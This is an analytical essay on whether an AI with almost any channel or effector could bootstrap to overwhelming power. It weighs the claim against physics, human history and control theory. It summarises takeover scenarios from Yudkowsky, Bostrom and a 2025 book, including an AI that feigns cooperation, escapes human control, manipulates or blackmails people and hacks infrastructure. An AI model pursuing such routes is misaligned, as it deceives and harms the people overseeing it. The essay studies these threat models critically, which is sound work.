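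*For FAI*, a LessWrong post whose title refers to "friendly" AI, raised similar doubts, complaining that stories about AI taking over relied on molecular nanotechnology without addressing the physics. One commenter replied with the example of living cells. Another accepted the example but drew the opposite lesson, arguing that life builds everything by stringing together a few dozen standard units, with errors at every step, and that this is the best available guide to what can work. Drexler had anticipated this point in 1981. Evolution proceeds by small steps and never produced wires or graphite composites, so its failure to produce assemblers is poor evidence that they are impossible, though it isn't evidence that they are possible either.

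### Deutsch and the right knowledge

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch made a broader claim, which does not depend on any one machine, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argued that people with the right knowledge can achieve any physical transformation that the laws of nature do not forbid. If no law forbade a transformation, but nobody could ever achieve it whatever they knew, he reasoned, then every attempt with every possible technology would fail. Deutsch held that this testable regularity would itself be a law of nature, so a law would forbid the transformation after all.

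One of his examples is a cube of intergalactic space the size of the solar system. It is emptier than any vacuum on Earth, but it contains about a billion tonnes of matter, mostly hydrogen. That would be enough for a space station and a colony of scientists, if someone there knew how to turn hydrogen into other elements and build with them.

The thesis supports the in-principle claim, but only half of it. According to the thesis, for every permitted capability there is knowledge that would produce it. The bootstrapping claim adds that an agent can acquire that capability starting from nearly any effector it happens to have. Somebody with perfect knowledge and no means of moving the hydrogen would leave the cube as empty as before. Deutsch thought that humans could get started because our hands, guided by the right knowledge, can build the tools that build everything else, but that reasoning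 doesn't automatically apply to a loudspeaker.

The thesis also gives no timetable. Deutsch listed evidence, along with matter and energy, among the things people need to keep creating knowledge, and evidence takes time to gather. Physics could permit a transformation, in his sense, that still requires more experiments than anyone will ever have time to run. He also held that human minds can already understand anything that can be understood, so an AI could outdo us only in speed and memory. If he was right, AI can make bootstrapping faster but cannot add to what it can eventually achieve.

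### A fast mind with a slow start

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a book chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses how much shorter it could be. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had circulated a draft in 2006. He thought that people underestimate intelligence because the word makes them think of professors instead of comparing humans with other animals. Humans began with poor claws and teeth and invented everything else, including guns, so he rejected the idea that intelligence is no match for a gun. He called intelligence "the foundation of human power" and considered social skill and strategy as much a part of it as mathematics.

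In the chapter, Yudkowsky then considers an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person but has no machinery of its own. The people and equipment it depends on seem almost motionless to it. In his answer, the AI chains capabilities together, as a hacker combines several small weaknesses to gain full control of a computer system. It uses human services to obtain crude molecular machinery, uses that to build better machinery, and looks for another route if one is blocked. Its aim is "rapid infrastructure", his term for the means to change the outside world quickly and on a large scale. Molecular machinery qualifies because its basic operations are fast and atoms are a ready supply of precise parts.

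He imagined that this might take about a week from when the AI could solve protein folding. If the AI thought a million times faster than people, that week would give it more than 19,000 years to think. After that, he argued, events would happen at the AI's pace, and people would lose before they had finished deciding to act. He said that he had invented the scenario and that a smarter mind would probably find something better.

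Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the choice of technology. If a project takes T years, a fraction f of that time goes on thinking, and the thinking speeds up by a factor s, the new time is

T × (f/s + 1 − f).

Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for furnaces, deliveries and test results. A millionfold speed-up reduces the thinking to about five minutes, but the project still takes a year. To finish in a week, the AI would have to complete all the physical work, including every failed experiment, in less than a week. Yudkowsky chose molecular machinery because it might make this possible, so his one-week timeline is only as credible as the machinery and the AI's ability to get it right with very few trials. AI systems have been able to predict the shapes of most known proteins for several years, but no one is close to building a molecular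 assembler. These systems are not the general, superhumanly fast mind Yudkowsky imagined, but their success shows that a large part of the work comes after predicting protein shapes.

In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Ben Goertzel (2015), an AI developer who took the prospect of superhuman AI seriously, objected that Yudkowsky and his allies had shown terrible outcomes to be possible and then talked as if they had shown them to be likely. The criticism applies well to the one-week story, although Yudkowsky repeated his general position even more forcefully in 2022. Drexler moved in the opposite direction. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) remarked that for years people could discuss nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and that "now it's the other way around". His later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, describes intelligence as a resource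 that greatly increases what people can build, with no need for a single machine that pursues its own plans.

### Direct and indirect reach

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its most systematic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Goertzel found nearly all of the book's core ideas in Yudkowsky's earlier writing, but Bostrom added definitions that make the reasoning easier to follow.

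In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. One does what a human mind does, but much faster. Another consists of many smaller minds working together. The third thinks better than humans in the way humans think better than other animals. These forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only slightly sooner than one. Bostrom called the tasks a system can do now its direct reach. Its indirect reach also includes whatever it could do after building other systems or abilities.

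He argued that all three forms have the same indirect reach because each could eventually create the others. To write out the reasoning, let I(S) be the set of tasks in the indirect reach of a system S. If S can build another system T, then S can do anything in I(T) by building T and putting it to work, so I(T) is contained in I(S). If T can also build S, then I(S) is contained in I(T), so the two sets are equal.

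The logic is sound, but the difficulty lies in what counts as "can build". A fast mind with a design for a new computer still needs a chip factory to make it. Bostrom extended the claim of equal indirect reach to present-day humanity, supposing that we will eventually create a superintelligence. The same reasoning could include the people of the Stone Age, since their descendants built the modern world. Two systems can therefore have equal indirect reach even if one needs tens of thousands of years and the help of several billion people to get there.

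According to the bootstrapping claim, nearly all effectors have the same indirect reach, as Bostrom said of minds. This is quite plausible for some pairs of effectors. An AI with a bank account can buy a robot arm, and an AI with a robot arm can do paid work and open a bank account, if the law and its customers allow it. Both routes depend on an existing economy.

### Six superpowers

Bostrom then asked which abilities an AI would need if it wanted to take control of the world. He named six:

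- Intelligence amplification, for improving its own mind.
- Strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation, for winning support and persuading people to release it.
- Hacking, for stealing computers, money and infrastructure.
- Technology research, for developing weapons, surveillance and space transport.
- Economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the rest.

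Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilization can do in that area. An AI with one superpower might use it to develop the others. For example, a system that is good at AI research could give itself better social skills. The first two superpowers improve the AI's plans, and the other four are ways of getting effectors. A persuasive AI can recruit people, an AI that hacks can take over machines, and an AI that earns money can hire people or buy machines. None of the four requires a body at the start, so Bostrom did not think that lacking one would hold a superintelligence back for long.

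In his takeover story, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI gradually takes over that work and gains the superpowers it lacks. It then prepares in secret, pretending to cooperate and escaping human control if it has to, and acts openly only when opposition can no longer stop it. This is a version of the contested claim, and it depends largely on secrecy.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom's superpowers follow only if "intelligence" means the ability to do nearly all the cognitive tasks that humans do. In that sense, a superintelligence will be good at persuasion and research more or less by definition. But elsewhere in the book Bostrom uses the word to mean skill at prediction and planning, and an excellent planner might still be a poor scientist or very bad at lying. The objection also applies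 to the forum commenter's defense of bootstrapping from around 2014, which assumed only good planning and enough time.

A reader replied beneath the essay that a few underlying skills, such as knowing how to learn, may account for most of what people can do. The reader cited the author Tim Ferriss, who had used such skills to succeed in several unrelated fields. Another reader suspected that such stories come mostly from the few people whose efforts happened to work out. A planner with enough time could presumably study persuasion or chemistry, but it would have to practise on real people and real chemicals, so it would again face physical delays that fast thinking cannot remove.

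### A low threshold

Bostrom's wise-singleton sustainability threshold marks how capable a system must be before its eventual success is more or less assured. A singleton is an agent, or a whole civilization acting as one, that has no opponents and no internal conflicts. It is wise if it is patient and very careful not to destroy itself. A set of capabilities exceeds the threshold if a wise singleton that had them could eventually take over much of the accessible universe.

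Bostrom thought the threshold was quite low. A superintelligence strong in only a few areas would exceed it if it had some effector with which to start bootstrapping. If human civilization was available to help, he thought a screen that a human accomplice could read might be enough. Present-day humanity would exceed the threshold without a superintelligence if it were wise and united. He estimated that the matter and energy then within reach could support at least 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives.

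Bostrom's threshold does not show what an AI could do to us, because it is defined for a singleton, which has no opponents, and for one that is patient. Nobody would cut off its electricity, and a path that takes a million years is as good as one that takes ten. Under these assumptions, the claim is a little stronger than the in-principle claim, because the agent starts from a definite set of capabilities. To reach the contested claim, Bostrom also needed the superpowers and the secret preparation, for which the evidence is much weaker. On his account humanity already exceeds the threshold, so an AI would gain no advantage over us by exceeding it too.

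### Brains and power

All of this depends on the inference that greater intelligence brings greater power, and the main evidence for it is our own species. Bostrom observed that a fairly small improvement on the brains of other apes was followed by a very large gain in control over the physical world. A further improvement might therefore bring another such gain.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, pointed out that this considers only one stretch of a longer history. The much larger increase in brain size and complexity that came before humans had no comparable effect. A mouse's brain weighs a little under half a gram and a chimpanzee's about 400 grams, nearly a thousand times as much. A human brain is only three or four times heavier than a chimpanzee's. The thousandfold increase brought no machines or cities, so brain size alone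 does not determine power. Bostrom compared the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

Davis also doubted that speed matters as much as Bostrom supposed. A machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can do everything the faster one can, if its owner is willing to wait ten times as long.

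MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Davis attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than he had made. Bostrom did not say that every gain in intelligence brings an equal gain in power, or that a superintelligence would be omnipotent. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being omnipotent. The time saved by faster thinking is exactly what worries MIRI. A community of scientist AIs that thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. Nothing in the history of mammals resembles that, so comparing elephants with mice is a poor guide to its effects.

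That is a fair answer to the comparison with elephants, but if speeding up a mind by a factor of a million is unlike anything that evolution did, then the success of humans isn't much of a guide either. MIRI also draws a comparison with a person who travels a thousand years into the past with whatever modern knowledge and technologies they want, and who could plausibly become very rich and powerful. Bringing the technologies makes this too easy. Someone who arrived with only the knowledge would be a better test of bootstrapping, because they would have to learn the language, find a patron and persuade a blacksmith to help before they could use it.

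MIRI concedes in a footnote that if a discovery requires a giant particle accelerator, building the accelerator may limit progress more than thinking speed does, and that people could then more easily monitor and regulate what the AI was doing. This is MIRI's most important concession, and it bears on both the resource-bound claim and the contested claim.

Humans differ from other animals in more than their brains. The sperm whale has the heaviest brain of any animal, about six times the weight of ours, but it has no hands. Chimpanzees have dexterous hands and have not developed industry. The human case therefore shows, at most, what a certain kind of mind can do with a certain kind of effector. It is little help in judging what the same mind could do with a less dexterous effector, such as a flipper.

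### The case for culture

Another explanation attributes much of human power to culture, the knowledge that people pass on and add to across generations. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argued in *The Cultural Niche* (2011) that humans spread across the world because they are unusually good at learning from one another, and that no individual is clever enough to work out alone how to live in the Arctic. European explorers, who were as intelligent as anyone else, have starved in places where the local people lived well.

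Bostrom acknowledged culture's role, but he credited our slightly better mental faculties with making culture possible. In *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's discussion of his chapter on superpowers, the organiser questioned this, saying that our ability to pass on knowledge does not obviously come from general intelligence and may depend on more specific skills. One participant mentioned three candidates from the literature: handling symbols, processing phrases nested inside other phrases, and sharing intentions with others. If one of these skills made the difference, the human example is stronger evidence for the power of better ways to communicate and store knowledge than for the power of a better individual mind.

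Another participant went further, arguing that a human of 20,000 years ago had capabilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet. Our brains have changed little since then, so the later gains must have come from writing, agriculture and the division of knowledge among specialists. Someone replied that Stone Age people had already spread over the planet, which chimpanzees never did. The participant who had made the comparison agreed that intelligence and adaptability had made this possible, through clothing, fire and varied stone tools, but maintained that these traits could not account for everything since.

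This seems right, and it weakens one version of the bootstrapping argument. An isolated genius with a pair of hands would not build a chip factory even in a hundred lifetimes without a growing population to try things out and remember the results. But an AI can read most of what people have written before it starts, its copies can share what they learn without having to teach one another, and it need not die after seventy years. The participant who made the case for culture agreed that a superintelligent AI that had acquired humanity's accumulated knowledge could become extremely powerful.

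The written knowledge an AI would inherit is incomplete, because practitioners also have tacit knowledge that they have never written down, such as how a good weld sounds or when a batch of steel is ready to pour. The starving explorers could read, and some carried books, but nobody had written down for them how the local people found and prepared their food. An AI with one robot arm and a complete library would know far more than those explorers did, but it would still have to learn the unwritten part from someone who could show it, or through many failed attempts.

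## Around 2014: A dispute over effectors and what counts as general intelligence

The commenter who made the bootstrapping argument was trying to defend another claim, about what the term "AGI" means. The exchange took place on LessWrong, under a link to a magazine article by Maddie Stone, "The Dominant Life Form In the Cosmos Is Probably Superintelligent Robots". The article reported an argument by the philosopher Susan Schneider that a society able to send radio signals is probably close to upgrading its own biology, so any aliens we detect are likely to be machines. BillK (2014) quoted the article in *Aliens are likely to be AI*, a mailing-list message sent on 20 December 2014, and dated it to the day before, so the exchange took place no earlier than 19 December.

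The defender of the claim wrote that an AGI would not be an AGI if it couldn't work out how to cross space and replicate itself from the resources it found there. A critic answered that nobody yet knows whether humans can do this, and that it would be silly to conclude from that that humans may lack general intelligence. The defender recommended the British Interplanetary Society's starship studies, NASA's lunar factory study, and Freitas and Merkle's survey. The defender argued that people can know how to do something before anyone has done it, and that self-replicating machines still needed only enough money and conviction.

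The critic objected to making interstellar expansion part of the meaning of "general intelligence", but did not dispute the engineering. In the forum's slang, they were debating whether an AGI must be able to "eat" its future light cone, the region of space and time that a signal sent now could ever reach. The critic held that a system could be generally intelligent even if practical limits prevented this. The critic thought an AGI probably could do it, but said "that's more like a theorem than a definition".

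The defender only then mentioned having assumed that the AGI has physical effectors, and made the bootstrapping argument. The defender also thought that ordinary humans could colonise the universe, though perhaps only after hundreds of years of work before the first starships left. If humans could do it and an AGI with effectors could not, the defender would "seriously question how general that intelligence is". The critic asked for links to the studies, and wondered why one shipload of people should be able to repeat what had taken a whole planet thousands of years.

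### Definition or theorem

The critic was right about the definition. A triangle is by definition a figure with three straight sides, and it is a theorem that its angles add up to 180 degrees on a flat surface. On a globe, a triangle that joins the North Pole to two points a quarter of the way around the equator from each other has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees, but it is still a triangle. Similarly, an AI that cannot replicate itself because it has no iron ore may be as intelligent as one that can.

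The critic also compared the defender's definition to an old puzzle about Socrates. If being mortal is part of what "human" means, nobody can be sure that Socrates is human until the hemlock kills him. Likewise, nobody could apply a definition of "general intelligence" that includes colonising the universe until they had seen it happen, which the defender estimated would take centuries.

The defender could have given a better answer, that "general intelligence" could refer to what a system would do if it had effectors and time. We call a lump of salt soluble without dissolving it, because we know what salt does in water. But the evidence for general intelligence would then have to come from something else, such as how well the system solves problems we can give it now. The claim about starships would be an inference from that evidence, which is roughly what the critic meant by a theorem.

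Some of the disagreement arose because the defender's first message required only that an AGI could "figure out how" to make the journey. Working out a plan is cognitive work, which is reasonable to expect of a general intelligence, but carrying it out takes more than that. A paralysed engineer may know exactly how to build a bridge but would still need steel and a crew. The two commenters moved from discussing planning to discussing execution without saying so.

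### The argument in premises

With the assumption about effectors included, the defender's argument has four premises:

1. Physics allows an agent to replicate itself from local materials and to spread between the stars.
2. From nearly any effector, some chain of steps leads to that ability.
3. A general intelligence can find the chain by planning.
4. The agent has enough time to complete the chain.

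If all four are true, a general intelligence with nearly any effector could eventually spread between the stars. The defender also reasoned in the other direction, from failure to a lack of general intelligence, and this needs more care. Let G stand for general intelligence, P for a path that starts from the agent's actual effectors and supplies, T for enough time and C for the capability. The argument has the form

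G and P and T → C,

and what follows from a failure is only

not C → (not G) or (not P) or (not T).

An agent may fail because it is unintelligent, badly placed or short of time. Anyone who blames its intelligence must first rule out the other two explanations. On the critic's isolated ship, P may be false even though everyone aboard is generally intelligent.

The first premise is fairly well supported. Living cells replicate from raw materials, and no known law forbids a starship. The defender's historical example is less helpful, because it overstates how much the nineteenth century got right about space travel. Jules Verne's 1865 novel launched its travellers from a cannon, which would have crushed them. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the basic rocket equation in 1903, and it then took 66 years and the industry of a superpower to land anyone on the Moon. The British Interplanetary Society's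 best-known starship, the uncrewed Daedalus probe of the 1970s, would have burned helium-3 collected from Jupiter's atmosphere. Its designers assumed an industry that already reached across the solar system, so their study is evidence of what such an industry could do, but offers very little evidence of how an agent with one effector would acquire it.

Planning, the third premise, works well when the parts are familiar. The forum post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* gives the example of an experienced engineer whose new circuit board has a good chance of working the first time. The engineer can rely on chips that other people have already studied in isolation. Nobody has studied the parts of a nanomachine this way, so the author expects that even a superintelligence would need to experiment.

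One reply discussed in the post is that an AI could simulate everything, since physicists know the relevant laws, but knowing the laws does not make the calculation feasible. On an ordinary computer, an exact simulation of 300 interacting particles with two states each must track 2³⁰⁰ numbers, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations that take far less computation and are often good enough, but they usually need experiments to find out where an approximation fails.

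An experiment also requires a way to observe the result, and the defender mentioned only effectors. billjackson7 treats sensors as an equal part of an agent's interface. A clever agent can get more out of the sensors it has, for instance by recovering sound from the tiny vibrations of objects in a video. But every channel has a maximum information rate, and to get past it the agent has to buy better sensors, build them or persuade someone to install them.

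The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that a path exists from nearly any effector, and the defender's own reading list contains reasons to doubt it. Freitas and Merkle list requirements for an acceptable molecular assembler design. The first is that it be "bootstrap-capable", meaning the finished system could make larger and more complex devices, including ones with a different architecture. They would not need to require this if nearly every design had it.

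"Every other capability" also needs a limit. A commenter on *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, a LessWrong post about whether a small pattern could control a large part of a simulated grid, pointed out that fully arbitrary control seems provably impossible. If one agent wants to turn the grid into a smiley face and an identical agent elsewhere wants a frowning one, they cannot both succeed, however well they plan. The commenter concluded that an agent needs a special environment with low entropy, like the one humans had. This roughly means an environment with usable energy and materials that are not all mixed together.

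### Humanity as an existence proof

The defender's comparison with humans is fair if both sides start with the same tools, supplies, numbers and time. If a million people with hand tools could build an industry on some planet, and a million copies of an AI with the same tools and equally good robot hands could not, the AI would lack something that people have.

Humans have shown less than the defender supposed. They went from bare hands to factories once, on Earth. Nobody has travelled to another star, so the claim that humans can colonise the universe is a forecast, not an existence proof. Getting from bare hands to factories was also the achievement of a species, so we should not expect an AGI that matched one person in every respect to repeat it.

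For most of human history, hands, brains and time were not enough. Our species is about 300,000 years old and began farming about 12,000 years ago, so it spent roughly 96 per cent of its existence without agriculture. A common explanation is that the climate of the last ice age was too cold, dry and unstable for farming. Neanderthals also had capable hands and made good tools, but they died out without smelting metal. Anyone asking how likely these developments were belongs to the species that achieved them, so they would find a success in their own past even if such successes were very rare.

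The critic's ship would start with much more knowledge than our ancestors had, but far fewer people. Between 1750 and 1950 the world's population averaged more than a billion, for a total of at least 200 billion person-years. A crew of 1,000 that never grew would need 200 million years to do as much work. This exaggerates the difficulty, since much of that work went into growing food, and the crew would not have to rediscover what was in the ship's library. The crew could also have children. If its numbers doubled every 25 years, it would reach about a billion people in 500 years, which is not far from the defender's timescale.

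But a colony can double only if it can feed, house and equip each new generation from what it finds. Small isolated groups have sometimes lost skills. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland around 10,000 years ago, leaving a population of a few thousand. Archaeologists have found that the Tasmanians once made bone tools and ate a lot of fish, but stopped doing both about 4,000 years ago. Joseph Henrich attributed this to each person having too few others to learn from. Other researchers dispute his explanation, and the Tasmanians may have found better uses for their time.

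The ship would also have left behind everything the biosphere provides without human effort. Robin Wordsworth, a planetary scientist quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025), would rather extend the whole biosphere beyond Earth than send only robots, or people who depend on mechanical life support. He suggests starting with closed ecosystems on the Moon, Mars or asteroids, modelled on Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse in Arizona where eight people began a two-year stay in 1991. Within about sixteen months, the oxygen in the air fell from 21 per cent to about 14, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were consuming oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, which the planners had not expected.

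An AI needs no oxygen, and its copies do not take twenty years to grow up, but it would need electricity and chips. A ship full of AIs would have to bring a chip factory or build one. An AI on Earth is in a much better position. The critic had allowed for this, suggesting that an AGI might be able to replicate itself with an industrial base but not without one, and that it would be an AGI either way.

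### An analogy from control theory

Control theory has a claim analogous to the one that nearly any effector is enough. It is only an analogy, because the results below concern systems much simpler than an economy and keep the effectors fixed, while bootstrapping adds new ones. The results are useful because they separate the claim that some path exists from the claim that a limited agent can follow it, which the defender conflated.

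Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, call a system controllable if its inputs can drive it from any state to any other in a finite time. For a linear system x′ = Ax + Bu, where x′ is the rate at which the state x changes, the engineer Rudolf Kalman found a simple test in the 1960s. If the state consists of N numbers, one writes out the columns of

B, AB, A²B, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B

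and checks whether N of them are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. B shows what the inputs change directly, AB shows what those changes go on to change, and so on down the line.

Balancing a stick on the palm is an example with one input, the position of the hand. The state has two numbers, the sideways position of the stick's top and its speed. For a nearly upright stick of length L, with g for the strength of gravity, B is (0, −g/L) and AB is (−g/L, 0). These vectors are independent, so a single hand can control both numbers. Moving the hand first changes the speed of the top, which then changes its position.

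One input is not always enough to control a whole system. A boiler that heats two identical rooms through pipes without valves cannot make one warmer than the other. Liu and Barabási describe a network with the same problem, in which one central node drives two others whose values always stay in a fixed proportion. A small change can fix this. If one of the two also changes at its own rate, as a draughty room does, the central node can control both by careful timing.

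*Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) cites a result that sounds much like the defender's sentence. If every node in a network can influence every other through some chain of links, and each node also influences itself, then for almost every choice of link strengths, input at any single node is enough to control the whole network. The paper adds that the necessary input may still be too large for any real actuator to deliver.

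Kalman's test sets no limit on the size of the input. Consider the system

x′ = x + u, with u between −1 and 1.

It has one number and one input that acts on it directly, so it passes. If x starts at 1.1, however, the strongest possible push towards zero gives x′ = 1.1 − 1 = 0.1, and x is still rising. With the full push from a starting value x₀, the state at time t is

x(t) = 1 + (x₀ − 1)eᵗ.

Starting from 1.1, x reaches about 15.8 after five units of time. The agent can never bring x back to zero from any start above 1 or below −1. Hu and Lin (2001) explain in *Null Controllability* that when its input is limited, a controllable system may be able to return to zero only from a restricted region. In this example, the region lies between −1 and 1.

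Extra time does not help an agent outside the region, and waiting can take an agent that starts inside out of it. If x starts at 0.9, the full push brings it to zero in 2.3 units of time. If x starts at 0.5 and the agent spends 0.7 units deciding what to do, x passes 1 and the agent can no longer bring it back to zero. A stronger effector would help, because doubling the maximum push doubles the width of the region. A fire that spreads faster than one person can carry water behaves similarly.

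In other systems, a weaker agent can get the same result by taking longer. In x′ = u, the state stays wherever the agent leaves it, like a pile of bricks. With the same limit on u, an agent can bring x from 1,000 to zero in 1,000 units of time, and one with half the strength needs twice as long. *A general result on the stabilization of linear systems using bounded controls* (Sussmann, Sontag and Yang, 1993) gives the general condition for bringing a linear system to rest from every start with limited inputs. The inputs must be able to act on whatever needs steadying, which is the usual requirement, and no part of the system may grow exponentially when left alone.

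More time may not be enough in a stable system either, if the agent wants to build something up. In x′ = −x + u, whatever the agent has built decays, as water drains from a leaky bath. If x starts at zero and the agent holds u at its maximum of 1, then x = 1 − e⁻ᵗ, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The agent can therefore never reach a target of 2, though it could if the maximum were 3.

### The cost of having few inputs

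Even when an agent can reach every state, reaching some of them may take too much effort. Researchers measure this effort by "control energy", the sum of the squares of the inputs, which need not be physical energy. *Controlling complex networks* (2012) notes that in a social network it could be the effort of changing a few people's opinions.

Pasqualetti and colleagues describe a chain of n nodes in which each node passes half of its value to the next at every step. The agent controls only the first node. A signal halves n − 1 times before it reaches the last node, so setting that node to 1 requires an input of 2ⁿ⁻¹. The energy required is the square of the input, 4ⁿ⁻¹. With 11 nodes, the input is 1,024 and the energy is over a million. Taking more time does not reduce the energy, because each signal travels down the chain and disappears off the end, so the agent cannot accumulate many small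 inputs into a large one.

For larger networks, Liu and Barabási report that the energy needed for the hardest task grows roughly as e^(N/D), where N is the number of nodes and D is the number the agent drives directly. With 100 nodes, this factor is about 3 × 10⁴³ for one driver, 5 × 10²¹ for two and 22,000 for ten. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) describes networks that are controllable in theory but need practically infinite energy unless they have a few more inputs at well-chosen points along the longest chains.

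These numbers make it hard for an agent to do everything through one effector, but they are rather favorable for bootstrapping. Adding a second driver reduces the required energy more than adding any later one, so an agent should use its first effector to get another before it tries anything ambitious. It also doesn't need to control the whole world at once. *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016) found that the energy rises exponentially with the number of target nodes, so steering only some of them takes substantially less energy than steering all of them. *Energy Scaling with Control Distance in Complex Networks* (2018) found that the energy also depends on how far the targets are from the drivers. Building the next tool should take relatively little energy, because it involves only a few targets close to the effector.

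Pasqualetti and colleagues also found that the energy needed to control some networks can stay constant as they grow, if the number of control nodes grows in proportion. An agent that keeps acquiring effectors could therefore avoid the exponential energy requirement, but only if it has the resources for the first few steps and each step leaves it better off.

### Whether time can replace resources

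The second premise fails when resources are short. Even if physics permits the goal and a perfect planner has unlimited time, there may be no sequence of steps that reaches the goal from what the agent has. Enough time can make up for a weak effector if finished work lasts and the agent's surroundings do not get worse. For example, a slow robot can eventually dig a large pit, but more time will not produce copper where there is none or keep a motor running after its bearings have worn out.

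The agent also has a deadline because its effectors wear out. Suppose that 1,000 robot arms last ten years each on average, and that one arm takes twelve years to build another, with materials and power always available. In the first year the arms build about 83 new ones and lose 100. After a century about 190 are left. If each arm could build another in five years, their number would instead double about every seven years, and wear would no longer set a deadline.

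An intelligent agent could turn the decline into slow growth by finding a simpler design that takes nine years to build instead of twelve. But it has to find the design while it still has arms to build it with, and after three centuries of decline it would have about seven left.

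## From 2022: Whether any channel to the world is enough

The forum commenter allowed the agent as much time as it needed. Yudkowsky made a bolder claim in June 2022, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, an essay of numbered reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. In the second, he claimed that a mind with enough cognitive power and "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" would "not find it difficult" to gain overpowering capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure. A channel of causal influence is anything through which an AI's output changes what happens outside its computer, such as an internet connection or a screen that somebody reads. Bandwidth is the rate at which a channel carries information, and Yudkowsky did not say how much he counted as medium.

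The older claim was that a path exists for a patient planner. Yudkowsky added that a powerful mind would find the path easy. This is close to a resource-bound claim, although he didn't specify supplies or a deadline. His word "overpowering" also makes it a contested claim, because the AI must succeed against people who would stop it if they could. His usual example was an AI that gets unsuspecting people to help it produce advanced molecular machinery like Drexler's assemblers.

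Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the point for a wider audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Resources for Chapter 6*, part of the book's online supplement, says the chapter "We'd Lose" explains how an AI could threaten people while it is "stuck inside a computer". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the AI first pays or blackmails people to act for it, then hacks the systems that control infrastructure, and finally acts more directly through machinery and robots. Another page of the supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, stresses that an AI could use "many different channels", and suggests that a superintelligence might not need robots at all.

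The 2025 version is easier to defend. An AI that can use the whole internet has customers, suppliers and millions of possible helpers, and if one refuses, it can try another. This is good evidence about the AI systems companies actually build, which they routinely connect to the internet, but much weaker evidence that *any* channel of moderate bandwidth would be enough.

### What a message can do

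Bandwidth is seldom what holds an agent back. Suppose that the complete design for a machine takes up 10 gigabits, or 10¹⁰ bits, and that the AI can send one megabit, or 10⁶ bits, per second. Sending the design takes

10¹⁰ / 10⁶ = 10⁴ seconds,

which is 2 hours and 47 minutes. Even the description of NASA's lunar factory, which by the summer study's highest rough estimate would need 10¹² bits, would take less than twelve days. A channel has to be very narrow before its speed matters. Somebody who typed out the AI's instructions at 40 words a minute would pass on about 32 bits a second, and would need almost ten years of typing day and night to finish the 10-gigabit design.

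The effect of a message also depends on the effectors at the other end, which billjackson7 distinguishes from the agent's commands. Sending a megabit per second to a lamp only makes it flicker, but if a machinist who knows Morse code is watching, the machinist could use the signals to build a working engine. A 3D printer that prints plastic can make an enormous variety of shapes, but no file will make it produce a microchip.

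The receiver also has to build the thing, test it and report back. If the design contains D bits, the channel carries R bits per second, and the work takes n rounds of building and testing that last a time t each, the total is

T = D/R + n × t.

T is 150 days for the 50 three-day rounds, plus less than three hours to send the 10-gigabit design over the one-megabit channel. A connection ten times faster would save two and a half hours, while a better design that works after five rounds would save 135 days. The figures are invented, but in most manufacturing projects the delay probably also comes from the workshop and the feedback from it. A helper who can report only that the machine broke gives the AI little to work with, however fast the connection is.

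Intelligence therefore matters mainly because it affects n, the number of rounds. Yudkowsky's claim requires n to be small, and whether it is depends on how much an AI could work out without building anything.

### Calculating instead of testing

Exact calculations are feasible only for the smallest systems, so physicists use approximations. The band gap, one of the most studied properties of solids, shows how good these approximations are. Electrons in a solid can have only certain energies, and the band gap is the width of the forbidden range between the energies that electrons normally fill and the empty ones above. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb.

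The standard method, density functional theory, tracks the density of electrons in each region instead of every interaction between electrons. It is fast, but its simpler versions consistently underestimate band gaps. A more elaborate method called GW accounts for how surrounding electrons respond to each electron. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions of GW with laboratory measurements. The most accurate version differed from the measured gap by about 0.3 electronvolts on average.

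With an error of that size, an engineer who trusted the calculation and skipped the test could make an LED of the wrong colour. The wavelength of an LED's light in nanometres is roughly 1,240 divided by the gap in electronvolts. A gap of 2.0 gives 620 nanometres, which is orange-red, while a gap of 2.3 gives 539, which is green.

More computing power helps only to a limited extent, because the work required for a conventional GW calculation grows as the fourth power of the number of atoms in the crystal's repeating unit. Ten times as many atoms take 10,000 times as much work. Großmann and colleagues started with measured gaps for 472 materials, but could attempt the most demanding versions only for the 171 with six atoms or fewer in the unit. The most accurate version gave results for 101 of them. The project used several million hours of processor time.

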